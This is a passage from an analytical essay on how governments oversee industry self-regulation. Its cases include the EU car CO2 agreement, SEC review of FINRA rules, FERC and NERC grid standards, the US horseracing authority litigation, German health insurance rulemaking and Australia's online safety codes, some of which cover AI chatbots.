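The role of the threat is also uncertain because both industries faced one, so there is no unthreatened industry to compare them with. Paper and PVC differ in much besides the price of the recycled material, including how hard the product is to collect and sort. The six cases come from only two industries, so they are not six independent tests. Interviews are also a weak way to measure whether a threat worked, because companies have little reason to admit that they acted only out of fear, and officials have good reason to claim credit.

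### The carmakers' promise

The European Union carried out its threat to legislate after making an agreement with the car industry. In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that new cars sold by its members would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations made similar promises for 2009. The Commission said it would propose a law if the industry fell short.

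The car industry delivered roughly 70% of the cut it had promised. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre on average, down from about 186 in 1995. In 2009 the EU replaced the agreement with Regulation 443/2009, which set a target average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target and had to pay a penalty for every gram above it on every car sold. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before the full target applied.

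The comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect. The figures come from laboratory tests, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road widened over these years, so part of the later improvement did not occur on the road. Fuel prices, car taxes and the recession after 2008 also influenced what people bought. Still, the law changed two things that are weak points according to the models.

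One problem was free-riding. The 1998 promise covered average emissions across a whole association, so a company that sold heavy, powerful cars could leave the cuts to its competitors. Under the regulation, that company itself faced a financial penalty.

The other was delay. The Commission's threat turned out to be real, but fourteen years passed between the promise and the first binding requirement. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a company weighs a cost fourteen years away at about half the same cost today. In Glachant's terms, $\delta$ was about 0.5 even for a carmaker that never doubted the law would come. The Commission could have shortened the wait by securing a law in 1998 that would take effect automatically if the industry missed its target. But that would have required a political majority, and voluntary agreements are often attractive because there isn't one.

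### When a threat brings in opponents

The carmakers' agreement and the recycling schemes support a modest version of the theory, in which a threat gets an industry to act but doesn't keep it acting. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a counterexample to even this version, in which an almost finished private agreement collapsed after the European Commission issued a threat that the industry found very credible.

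The agreement concerned shipping containers. The standard international container does not fit the pallets common in Europe, so European operators used a variety of incompatible boxes. Moving goods between trucks, trains and ships often meant unloading one box and filling another. In the mid-1990s a group of firms specialising in combined road and rail transport began working on a common design in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had a preliminary agreement. Their long container would hold up to 33 pallets, against 25 for the comparable international one, and could be stacked on ships and barges.

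In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise the design as an official European standard. Use would remain voluntary, but the Commission let the industry understand that further legislation might follow if firms did not adopt it. It never said what this legislation would involve, and it did nothing to stop the rumours that spread. The rumours were of tax breaks for the new container, transport subsidies limited to firms that used it, and a ban on all other containers after a transition period.

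Road hauliers, short-sea shippers and barge operators had mostly stayed away from the committee because taking part was expensive and the result would not bind them. Once there was a chance that it would, many joined to change the design or to stop it. The consensus broke down, and CEN never held a vote.

The opponents also found that politicians were easier to reach than a technical committee. Barge operators argued that many barges could fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, losing a quarter of their capacity. Deep-sea shippers persuaded the European Parliament to narrow the container to fit their ships, which meant it could no longer carry the pallets it was meant for. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, discussed the proposal once and dropped it from the agenda. After a reshuffle inside the Commission, officials who preferred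 to let each kind of transport develop separately prevailed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008 and allowed a longer container that the shipping industry had wanted.

Meyer reads the case as contradicting the assumption that firms want above all to avoid regulation. The road-rail firms may have welcomed a law, since it would have pushed their competitors to use a container designed around road-rail needs. In the models, a firm is willing to compromise because a law would cost it money, so a firm that expects to gain from the law has no such reason. Group A in the earlier bargaining example lost its reason to compromise in the same way when the ministry's rule became worth +9 to it.

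The theory also assumes a fixed set of negotiators, such as Segerson and Miceli's firm or Scharpf's parties. But a threat makes the outcome matter more, which gives firms that had ignored a voluntary standard a reason to join the negotiations. Meyer argues that competitors with different interests can usually agree only when a small, like-minded group negotiates, so a threat can remove the condition that made agreement possible.

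Finally, the models represent the legislature only as a probability of legislation. The container makers and shippers faced a Commission, a Parliament and a Council, and could lobby each of them to block the law. The Commission's procedure gave Parliament and the Council more control over the standard. Each new control gave opponents another chance to stop the process, whereas Héritier and Eckert's second hypothesis would predict a better result from the added control.

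This counterexample has weaknesses. It is a single case, based on 18 interviews and documents, and the industry had already gone six years without adopting the 1997 design when the Commission stepped in. Without a threat, the road-rail firms might have finished their standard and had everyone else ignore it. The threat was also unusual. Scharpf's mechanism works only if the parties want to avoid what the state might decide, but the Commission threatened to promote or impose a design that one side had written. That side therefore had no reason to make concessions, and its opponents had a strong reason to fight.

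The collapse was also not clearly bad for the public. Meyer considers the design a large improvement on the existing mix of containers, but barge operators would have had to pay for a standard they had not helped to write. The threat of a law gave them a reason and an opportunity to object. Mayntz worries that private negotiators will shift costs onto outsiders. In this case the outsiders blocked the deal, and Europe kept its incompatible containers.

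## The right to approve or reject industry's rules

A government with the right to ratify an industry's rules can reject them without threatening a new law. The United States has used this arrangement in the securities industry since the 1930s. Congress later set up similar arrangements for the electricity grid and horse racing but gave the agencies different powers. The horse racing arrangement has been in litigation since 2021.

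### A brokerage rule at the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it. *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016) reports that FINRA regulates nearly 4,000 firms and about 640,000 brokers, and that its fines totaled $95.1 million in 2015.

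When a customer brings a claim against a broker, the claim appears in a public database that investors can check. FINRA's rules let brokers ask arbitrators to have the claim deleted, and investor advocates objected that arbitrators agreed far too often. In September 2020 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a stricter procedure.

FINRA's staff draft a rule like this one, often after asking firms and the public for comments, and FINRA's board approves the draft. The SEC then publishes it and invites comments. The SEC has 45 days from publication, or 90 if it extends the deadline, to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings. If it opens proceedings, the limit is 240 days. If the SEC misses a deadline, the rule takes effect as if the SEC had approved it.

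The SEC must approve a proposed FINRA rule that it finds "consistent with" the Securities Exchange Act, even if it would have written a different one. But the Act says that FINRA's rules must be designed to prevent fraud and protect investors, and must not burden competition unnecessarily, so the SEC can reject a rule that protects investors badly. FINRA bears the burden of showing that its draft meets these requirements.

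The SEC cannot edit the draft, but it can make its doubts known, and FINRA can then amend or withdraw the proposal. In the complaints case, the SEC opened proceedings, critics wrote in, and FINRA withdrew the draft in May 2021. FINRA filed a revised version in July 2022, which required the arbitrators to be unanimous and let state securities regulators take part in hearings. The SEC approved that version on April 12, 2023, 240 days after publishing it.

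A separate section of the Act lets the SEC change existing rules of FINRA and the stock exchanges through its own rulemaking, but it rarely does. In 1988 it used this power to stop exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. Two years later a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the power did not reach that far into corporate governance. The SEC urged the exchanges to adopt a similar policy themselves, and they did so in 1994.

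The SEC sometimes rejects proposed rules outright. Exchanges go through the same approval procedure as FINRA, and between 2018 and March 2023 the SEC rejected more than 20 of their proposals to list funds that hold bitcoin. It approved such proposals in January 2024, after a court found one of the refusals arbitrary. But an overall approval rate would be a poor measure of the SEC's rigour, because the agency receives well over a thousand filings a year, and many are fee changes and other routine matters that take effect as soon as the exchange or FINRA files them.

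### How much a veto can get

A simple model shows why an agency with a veto may still end up with a weak rule. Suppose rules range in strictness from 0 to 10. The industry wants a 4, the agency wants an 8, and each prefers the outcome closest to its ideal. There is no rule yet, and firms' ordinary conduct amounts to a 2.

If the agency can only approve or reject a proposal, the industry submits a 4. The agency approves it because 4 is closer than the current 2 to the 8 it wants. It could refuse and hope for a better draft, but the 2 would remain in force in the meantime, and the industry knows this. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal described the proposer's advantage in 1978, in work on school budgets that voters could only accept or reject.

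A veto is much better at stopping the industry from weakening an existing rule. If a rule of strictness 6 is in force and the industry proposes replacing it with a 4, the agency refuses. An industry that expects the refusal won't file the proposal.

Now let the agency rewrite the rule at a cost $k$, in the same units, which covers staff time, lawsuits and the risk of mistakes. The agency leaves a draft of strictness $s$ alone if

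$$8 - s \le k,$$

so the industry submits the mildest draft that the agency will not bother to rewrite, or a 4 if even that is safe.

| Agency's cost of rewriting | Strictness of the industry's draft | Drafts refused or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 4 | 0 |
| Cannot rewrite | 4 | 0 |

The right to amend industry's rules helps only if the agency could use it with reasonable effort and expense. If an agency has full legal power to rewrite the rules but no staff who know how, industry submits the same draft it would submit to an agency without that power.

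The number of refusals is zero in every row, although the strictness of the rule ranges from 4 to 7. This is because the industry in the model always knows what the agency will accept. Real refusals therefore partly reflect bad guesses, or a wish to make the agency say no in public. The complaints rule would count as one approval and no refusals, even though FINRA withdrew the first draft and changed it. Comparing first drafts with approved texts would reveal such changes, but not what the industry had already left out of those drafts.

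### The electricity grid after 2003

An industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has written standards for running the grid since the late 1960s. For most of that time utilities followed them voluntarily. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility had not trimmed enough. An alarm system had failed, so the utility's operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The outage spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

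A joint US–Canadian task force found that the utility and its regional coordinator had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not penalise them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. A utility that skimps on tree trimming saves the whole cost, while most of the damage may fall on its neighbours, which is the defection problem that Knill and Lehmkuhl describe. People in the industry had understood this problem for years, and NERC had been asking Congress for enforceable standards since the late 1990s. The bills stalled until the blackout made the issue hard to avoid, and Congress acted in 2005.

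Under the 2005 law, a standard still begins with NERC, where utilities and other interested groups vote on drafts. The standard takes effect only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. That gives FERC broad grounds for refusal, although it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. The law sets no deadline for FERC's decision. FERC must send any standard it rejects back to NERC. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. Hammond observes that courts and scholars often wrongly assume that an overseeing agency can always issue its own rules.

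FERC's first big decision, in March 2007, covered 107 proposed standards. It approved 83, ordered changes to 56 of those, and held the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. FERC rejected none of the standards but found something lacking in 80, so counting only rejections would understate its scrutiny.

FERC can order a standard, which makes it stronger than the bottom row of the table suggests. In April 2013 gunmen shot and damaged transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to propose a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

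The industry vote was the weak point, because the people who would have to obey a standard could vote it down even when FERC had ordered it. In 2010 FERC told NERC to fix this, and NERC's board gained the power to push a standard through when a vote fails to produce what FERC ordered. The board used this power in 2024 for a standard on how solar, wind and battery plants behave when the grid is disturbed. FERC still depends on NERC to write the text, but a majority of utilities can no longer block it so easily.

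### Horse racing and the "consistent" rule

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. Four of its nine board members come from the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mostly handles competition and consumer protection, had 60 days to decide on each rule the Authority proposed. It had to approve any rule that was "consistent" with the Act and with rules it had already approved.

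Congress copied much of this from the securities law but left out the SEC's power to change existing rules. The FTC also took a narrow view of what "consistent" let it consider. When commenters objected to the Authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy choices. Its review still had some effect. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the US government's position, reports that the FTC told the Authority in March 2022 to modify draft rules that did not fit the FTC's reading of the Act.

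Horse owners' and trainers' associations sued. In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the law unconstitutionally gave a private body the power to make rules, because the FTC could not second-guess them. The next month the FTC rejected the Authority's anti-doping rules because the ruling had put the law in doubt, not because it objected to their content. It approved them the following spring. Counting this rejection as evidence of tough oversight would therefore be misleading.

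Within weeks, at the end of 2022, Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, in nearly the same words that govern the SEC. The Fifth Circuit accepted in 2024 that this fixed the problem with rulemaking, and the Sixth and Eighth Circuits agreed.

The FTC's control over the Authority's rules is less complete in practice than in law. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* points out that the rules bind people just as before unless the FTC chooses to act. The FTC must still approve a consistent draft, and if it dislikes the policy, it must then go through its own rulemaking, by which time the rule may already be in force. When the challengers raised this timing problem, Judge Duncan answered in the Fifth Circuit's latest opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association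 v. Black* (2026), that the FTC could postpone a rule's effective date, or adopt its own policy first and then refuse drafts inconsistent with it. Both options require the FTC to know in advance what it wants, which is difficult for an agency that relies on the Authority's knowledge of horses.

The courts then split over enforcement. The Authority and a contractor can investigate, issue subpoenas, search barns, bring charges and impose fines without asking the FTC. An administrative law judge and then the FTC can afterwards review a fine from scratch. Duncan finds this review too late, because the search has already taken place and anyone who settles may never get a federal decision. The FTC also has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in a trailer. The Authority imposed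 a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, and the FTC declined to review the decision. The Authority's website had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026.

The Sixth Circuit takes the opposite view, reasoning that the FTC can write rules for the Authority's investigations, for example against overbroad subpoenas, and can reverse any fine. Duncan replies that the FTC cannot use a rule to take over powers that the statute assigns to someone else. The government's brief gives an example in which later review seems adequate. If the Authority decides from a race video that a jockey used the whip too often, an FTC judge can watch the same video and decide afresh. Later review cannot undo a search, however. The whip example may still be enough to save the law, because the challengers attacked the whole enforcement scheme rather than its use in a particular case, and under the usual test they lose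 if the scheme is valid in some applications.

In October 2024 the Supreme Court put the Fifth Circuit's enforcement ruling on hold, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association*. In June 2025 it set aside the judgments of all three appeals courts and told them to reconsider in light of a new decision on private bodies. The Sixth Circuit unanimously upheld the law again in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The Fifth Circuit again struck down the enforcement provisions on June 11, 2026. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again by that date.

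In August 2026 the government and the Authority each asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. Sauer and colleagues agree that the appeals courts conflict on enforcement but see no conflict on rulemaking. Meanwhile, the law stayed in effect but applied unevenly. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, written after the June ruling, Texas tracks could not send their race broadcasts out of state because Texas had not joined the scheme, while Louisiana's tracks continued to send theirs under a court order that blocked enforcement against them.

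### What the constitutional test leaves out

The courts in these cases were applying the private non-delegation doctrine, which allows a private body to help exercise government power only if the body is subordinate to an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it. The doctrine developed in two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

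The doctrine helps courts distinguish real oversight from nominal oversight in some cases. It exposed the horseshoe problem, and the threat of losing in court led Congress to give the FTC a power it probably should have had from the start. But a court hearing a challenge to a whole statute considers what the agency could do, not whether anyone there reads the drafts or whether the staff would recognise a bad one.

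The decision that sent the horseracing cases back, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), illustrates this. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a subsidy fund that telephone companies pay into, and a private company prepares the financial projections behind each quarter's charge. Under the FCC's rules, the charge takes effect if the commissioners do nothing for 14 days. The Fifth Circuit had objected to that rule, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. According to Duncan's summary, it did so because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and has a chance to revise its projections, which are arithmetic and not policy.

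That result may be sensible for arithmetic, but an approval right that has become a formality could also pass the test, since the agency would keep all its powers on paper. Hammond goes further and concludes that the doctrine offers no real check on self-regulatory organizations. She wrote before the horseracing rulings, which show that the doctrine can at least force a change to a statute.

### What gives approval its force

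The original horseracing law had two weaknesses: the FTC could refuse a rule only on narrow grounds, and it could not change one. FERC cannot write standards either, but it can refuse one as contrary to the public interest, which gives the industry a reason to negotiate for its approval. The SEC has both a substantive standard and the power to amend. A broad standard can partly make up for the lack of a power to amend, at least when the agency can wait for a better draft. Waiting is a problem when there is no existing rule to fall back on.

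Neither power helps an agency that takes the industry's analysis on trust. Hammond finds that agencies tend to defer to self-regulatory organizations and that courts then defer to the agencies, so no one may ever examine an industry's rule closely. A later case shows that courts can refuse to defer. Several exchanges owned the company that clears American options trades, and it wanted to pay them dividends in return for new capital. The SEC approved the plan in 2016. A federal appeals court sent the matter back in 2017 because the SEC had accepted the company's claim that the dividends were reasonable without checking it. After doing its own analysis, the SEC rejected the plan in 2019.

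The SEC reached opposite conclusions about the same plan, under the same legal powers, depending on whether it analyzed the plan itself. This is stronger evidence for the value of independent expertise than any comparison between industries, though it is a single case and the SEC's leadership had changed between the two decisions. It also suggests an agency that loses its experts can lose much of its power to approve or reject rules without any change in the law.

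Agencies need time to apply their expertise to a proposed rule, and the consequences of running out of time differ. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule is deemed approved, so an industry gains when the agency is overloaded. A horseracing rule cannot take effect without the FTC's approval, but 60 days is little time for an agency with no tradition of veterinary work to evaluate a medication rule. FERC has no deadline and can study a standard as long as it likes, but the grid operates without that standard in the meantime. A deadline is probably worth having, provided the agency can extend it for difficult rules and missing it doesn't count as approval.

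Finally, the agency needs a way to act if it rejects the industry's rules. Australia's online safety regulator can write its own standard when an industry code falls short, and the European Commission has a similar option for its AI code. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause, or end its regulatory role altogether. But Hammond cites figures showing that FINRA has nearly as many employees and as much revenue as the SEC, and she judges that the big overseeing agencies could not take over their self-regulators' work without extraordinary increases in staff and budget. FINRA has little reason to fear abolition, since the SEC would then have to supervise some 640,000 brokers alone. The SEC can use its smaller powers without taking on all that work, for example by taking over a single investigation or removing one director.

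## The right to write the rules when industry does not

A substitution right lets a government that rejects an industry's draft write the rules itself instead of waiting for a better draft. Germany has had such rights in its public health insurance since the early 1930s. Australia has used one since 2022 to get safety rules for online services, and some of these rules now cover AI chatbots.

### Designing the fallback

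A substitution right needs a deadline, because otherwise the side that prefers the existing rules can keep talking indefinitely. It also needs a test for whether the industry has failed. Under German hospital law, the health ministry can set the rules itself once one of the negotiating parties declares that the talks have failed. This test is easy to apply, but a party that wants the ministry's rule can end the talks to get it. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can act when an industry code protects the public too little. This test covers weak rules as well as missing ones, but the regulator has to know what a good code would contain.

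The fallback itself affects whether the parties agree. Suppose doctors and insurers are negotiating a fee increase of $x$ percent, and an arbitrator will set it if they fail. The doctors expect the arbitrator to award $f_D$ and the insurers expect $f_I$. Going to arbitration costs the two sides the equivalent of $c_D$ and $c_I$ percentage points in delay and lawyers. The doctors accept any $x$ of at least $f_D - c_D$, and the insurers any $x$ up to $f_I + c_I$, so a deal is possible only if

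$$f_D - f_I \le c_D + c_I.$$

If the doctors and insurers both expect an award of 6 and arbitration costs each side 0.5, they can settle anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5. If the doctors expect 7.5 and the insurers expect 5, the doctors won't accept less than 7 and the insurers won't pay more than 5.5, so they end up in arbitration even though both dislike it. A fallback therefore works better if the parties can predict its outcome, for example because the arbitrator follows published criteria.

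Parties can still reach a deal when the fallback favours one side. If everyone knows the arbitrator will award 9, the insurers agree to roughly 9. Such a fallback prevents a deal when the parties can't adjust the terms to match it, as with group A in the earlier bargaining example. Fees are easy to adjust, but a choice between two payment systems, or a decision on whether email providers must scan for illegal images, often isn't.

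Arbitrators who split the difference can also discourage compromise, since each side then gains from an extreme opening position. To remedy this, the economist Carl Stevens proposed in 1966 that the arbitrator be required to pick one side's final offer unchanged. An association with divided members may also prefer an imposed rule it can complain about to an agreement it has to defend.

### How German health insurance makes its rules

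German health care, Mayntz's example of the intervention right, also has several layers of substitution. Associations of doctors, hospitals and insurers negotiate fees. If doctors and insurers fail to agree, an arbitration board sets the contract terms. Doctors and insurers have equal numbers of seats on the board, and impartial members can break a tie.

A separate body, the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), decides which treatments the insurers pay for. It brings together four umbrella organisations of doctors, dentists, hospitals and insurers. Five of its 13 voting members come from the insurers, five from the providers, and three are impartial. Patients' representatives can put topics on the agenda but cannot vote. A decision normally needs seven votes, and the committee's directives bind providers, insurers and patients. They rank below statutes and ministry regulations but above contracts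 between the associations.

If insurers and providers deadlock, the impartial members' votes decide, so the ministry rarely has to write a rule just because the two sides disagree. Josef Hecken, the committee's chair since 2012, nevertheless tried to avoid decisions that depended on those votes. In a farewell interview, Presseagentur Gesundheit's *Der Leitwolf geht* (2026), he argues that self-government would become absurd if every decision passed only on the thirteenth vote.

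The committee's predecessors were slower. *Patientenbeteiligung im Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss* (Köster 2013) draws on ten interviews with committee members and a ministry official from late 2004 and early 2005. One long-serving member admitted that blocked and slow decisions had made politicians question whether the old committees should keep the job. Parliament merged them into the G-BA in 2004. In 2025 the G-BA met its statutory deadlines in 96% of 605 procedures, according to its *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026). That is a good record on speed, but it doesn't show whether the decisions were sound.

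The committee must send its directives to the health ministry, which has two months to object. The ministry can ask for more information or attach conditions to its approval. It can issue a directive itself if the committee fails to make a necessary decision in time, or fails to fix the problem behind an objection by the ministry's deadline. Some decisions, such as those on quality assurance, need no ministry review.

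### When the ministry stepped in

The best-known case of the ministry writing the rules itself concerned hospital payment, where it used a separate power in the hospital law. A reform passed in 1999 required insurers and hospitals to replace payment by the day with a fixed price for each type of case. In 2000 they chose an Australian classification as their starting point. Talks on the German version broke down in the summer of 2002, and on September 19 the ministry issued the system by ordinance, with 664 case groups. Hospitals could adopt it in 2003 and had to switch in 2004.

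The ministry could act within about three months because the parties had already chosen the classification and hospitals had supplied cost data for it. It also had to issue the 2004 version, but the parties agreed on the 2005 version themselves. A ministry that reliably steps in spares both sides unpopular choices, which may tempt them to leave the next one to the ministry. In 2012 the ministry intervened again to introduce a new payment system for psychiatric hospitals.

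The ministry has also replaced one of the joint committee's directives. In February 2005 the committee restricted coverage of liquid and tube feeding. Patients' representatives on the committee had largely agreed, but Köster reports that other patient groups disowned the decision and campaigned against it. The ministry objected, and that August it issued its own directive with broader coverage.

Only a handful of documented objections led to a public fight, compared with the 5,000 decisions the committee made between 2004 and September 2021 and the 700 it made in 2025. These figures don't give an objection rate, because the ministry doesn't review every decision and a conditional approval can change a directive without counting as an objection.

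The ministry could influence the committee's decisions just by hinting at an objection. In early 2004 the committee had to define which chronically ill patients would pay less towards their care, and when insurers would cover travel to treatment. Voting members told Köster that the ministry, nervous about the headlines, put an official in "every smallest working group" and sometimes presented disagreements about content as legal concerns. The directives were less restrictive than the doctors and insurers had planned. Patients' representatives said that once the ministry hinted at an objection, they needed only a few good arguments to win.

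This is evidence that a reserved power can change a draft before anyone uses the power. But the evidence comes from people describing their own influence, and some of them were unsure whether the ministry or their own arguments had changed the draft. The interviewees also doubted that the ministry had the resources to write many rules itself. The committee probably feared a delay and a public dispute more than rules written by the ministry. The ministry also had a reason to hold back, because the committee, rather than the government, takes the blame for unpopular cuts.

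### The 2009 limit

In November 2004 the committee ended insurance coverage of hospital proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment, for breast cancer, except in clinical studies. It had found too little evidence that the treatment worked. The ministry objected in January 2005. It argued that the committee should have considered studies of conventional radiation, which affects tumours in the same way, and had given too little weight to the milder side effects of protons. The committee sued the ministry, its supervisor, and won in three courts, the last being the Federal Social Court in May 2009.

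The ruling, reproduced in Universität Marburg's *Fall 13*, limits the ministry to checking whether a directive is legal. The statute gave the ministry a right to object but did not specify the grounds, so the judges looked at the statute's history. A 1932 ordinance had required the committee's predecessor to get the labour minister's consent. In 1955 parliament dropped that requirement but kept the minister's power to act if the committee failed. The judges concluded that parliament had deliberately given up control over content.

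There is also a constitutional argument for limiting the ministry's power. Germany can let a self-governing body make binding rules because the people affected take part and contribute their expertise. If officials could rewrite directives whenever they preferred a different policy, that justification would no longer hold, and the ministry would be making regulations without meeting the constitution's requirements for them. The same limit applies to substitution, which the ministry may use when the committee has broken the law, including by failing to make a required decision, but not to impose its own view of good medicine.

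The ministry has more control over procedure. It must approve the committee's rules for evaluating treatments, and the court accepted that this review can cover more than their legality. In 2016 the ministry proposed a power to order specific changes when it refused approval. The G-BA (2016) objected that this would in effect give the ministry control over content, but parliament adopted a version of the power in 2017. A ministry can thus influence many later decisions by setting the standard of evidence, without ruling on individual treatments.

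An objection also delays a decision, even if the ministry loses in court. In 2010 the committee voted to exclude most uses of glinides, a group of diabetes drugs. The ministry objected and the committee sued. A court sided with the committee in 2015, and the exclusion took effect in July 2016.

The government can still bypass the committee by changing the law, and the prospect of this has prompted the committee to act. In early 2019 the health minister, Jens Spahn, proposed letting the ministry add treatments by ordinance, using as his main example liposuction for lipoedema, a painful build-up of fat that mostly affects women. Hecken then offered a quick solution, and in September the committee approved coverage for the most severe stage while a trial it had commissioned was still under way. It extended coverage to all stages in 2025, after the trial had shown a benefit. The pressure got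 some patients treatment years earlier, but only because the committee acted before it had the evidence it would normally require, and the early approval would look like a political mistake if the trial had failed.

Sometimes the committee wants the state to decide and the state declines. Hecken considered insurance coverage of a prenatal blood test for Down syndrome and similar conditions an ethical question, and asked parliament for four years to rule on it. Parliament did not, and the committee approved coverage itself. A substitution right does not help if the authority that holds it, or could create it, does not want the responsibility.

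### Australia's online safety codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 gives industry associations the first chance to write rules on illegal and harmful material. The eSafety Commissioner can request a code and set a deadline of at least 120 days. She registers the code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If the code doesn't, or if the associations don't submit one, she can write a binding industry standard.

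Standards are enforced more strictly than codes. When a company breaches a code, the Commissioner first directs it to comply, and the company faces a penalty only if it disobeys. A breach of a standard can lead straight to a penalty. The maximum is now A$49.5 million in either case. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer their own code even if a standard would contain much the same rules.

In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for codes on how eight parts of the industry would deal with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. The associations delivered drafts that November. In February 2023 Inman Grant told them the drafts were unlikely to pass, and they submitted stronger versions at the end of March.

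She accepted five of these, for social media, app stores, hosting companies, internet providers and device makers. She refused two, one for private communication, including email, messaging, dating and online games, and one for websites and apps, including online file and photo storage. She objected mainly that the two codes did not commit enough of these services to look for known child abuse images. Companies can do this by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and comparing it with the fingerprints of images already identified as illegal.

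She held back her decision on the code for search engines because Microsoft and Google had begun adding generative AI to search after the associations started drafting. The associations revised the code within about three months. The new version required companies to keep AI-made child abuse material out of search results and to stop their AI features from producing it. She registered it in September 2023.

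The two replacement standards took longer. The Commissioner published drafts in November 2023, and privacy groups and companies including Apple and Signal warned that the drafts could force providers to scan encrypted messages. The final standards, issued in June 2024, require services to detect and remove known child abuse and terrorist material where technically feasible. A provider does not have to weaken its encryption, but must then take other action against the material. The standards also cover AI services at high risk of producing such material and platforms that distribute AI models. They took effect on December 22, 2024.

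Inman Grant has used them against AI companies. In September 2025 she formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, had produced sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company withdrew the services from Australia. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face tightened its terms of use after she raised concerns about Australians misusing models hosted there.

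In July 2024, the Commissioner requested a second round of codes to keep pornography and material on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders away from children. She registered three in June 2025 but asked for further commitments in the rest, particularly on AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner). She said publicly that she would write standards if the industry's response was inadequate. The industry added the commitments, and she registered six more codes in September. Since March 2026, services whose chatbots can produce sexual content or encourage self-harm have had to keep children from such conversations, in many cases by checking users' ages.

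### Speed, drafting and better drafts

| Rule | What came before | Time until the state issued its rule |
|---|---|---|
| German hospital payment system | Talks failed in the summer of 2002 | About 3 months |
| German tube-feeding directive | Committee decision of February 2005 | 6 months |
| Australian standards for messaging, websites and storage | Refusal of two codes at the end of May 2023 | Nearly 13 months |

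In Australia, the first five codes took effect 20 months after the Commissioner's request, and the standards took effect after 32 months. Refusing the two codes therefore left those services without a binding rule of this kind for about a year longer. An industry that profits from delay could deliberately submit a weak code. The Commissioner could shorten the wait by preparing a standard while the industry is still drafting its code, but she would then do much of the work that delegation was meant to spare her.

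Both governments needed less expertise than if they had started from nothing. The German ministry finished a system that the parties had half built, and the Commissioner could borrow from the refused codes and the five she had accepted. She still had to run her own consultation and fix her first draft on encryption. The government had also quadrupled her office's basic annual funding in 2023, to A$42.5 million. The German ministry's three months are probably a poor guide to how fast it could write a medical directive, because the ministry has no scientific staff comparable to the committee's.

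The Australian evidence that substitution improves drafts is stronger than the German evidence, because outsiders can compare the successive versions. Industry added AI provisions to the search code after the Commissioner refused to approve it without them, and added commitments on AI companions to the later codes after she threatened to impose standards. She had already carried out that threat once, so companies had good reason to believe her. But parents and journalists were also worried about chatbots in 2025, and parliament had just passed a minimum age of 16 for social media. Companies may have expected to face tougher rules whatever she did.

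The two refused codes are the clearest counterexample. Their drafters knew that the Commissioner would impose a standard if she refused the codes, and they still did not offer enough scanning. Some providers object to scanning in principle, and a company that has promised its customers privacy may find it easier to explain scanning that the law requires than scanning it agreed to. Others may have guessed, correctly, that the Commissioner would not in the end require them to weaken encryption. For such companies, a standard was no worse than the code she wanted.

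## Inspection and penalties behind self-policing

In many industries, a private body enforces the rules by inspecting its members, investigating complaints and fining offenders. The government usually keeps the right to intervene, so it can also send its own inspectors to individual firms or prosecute them.

### Why an industry body investigates too little

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) model a self-regulatory organization that polices fraud among brokers. A client gives a broker money to invest. The broker learns whether the investment did well, but the client does not, so a dishonest broker can report a bad result and keep the difference.

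Clients can encourage brokers to report honestly by promising a fee for every good result. The industry body can also discourage lying by investigating reports of bad results and fining brokers who lied. The more often it investigates, the smaller the fee clients have to offer. Brokers prefer large fees, so a body that serves brokers investigates less than clients would want. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives brokers market power even if they otherwise compete.

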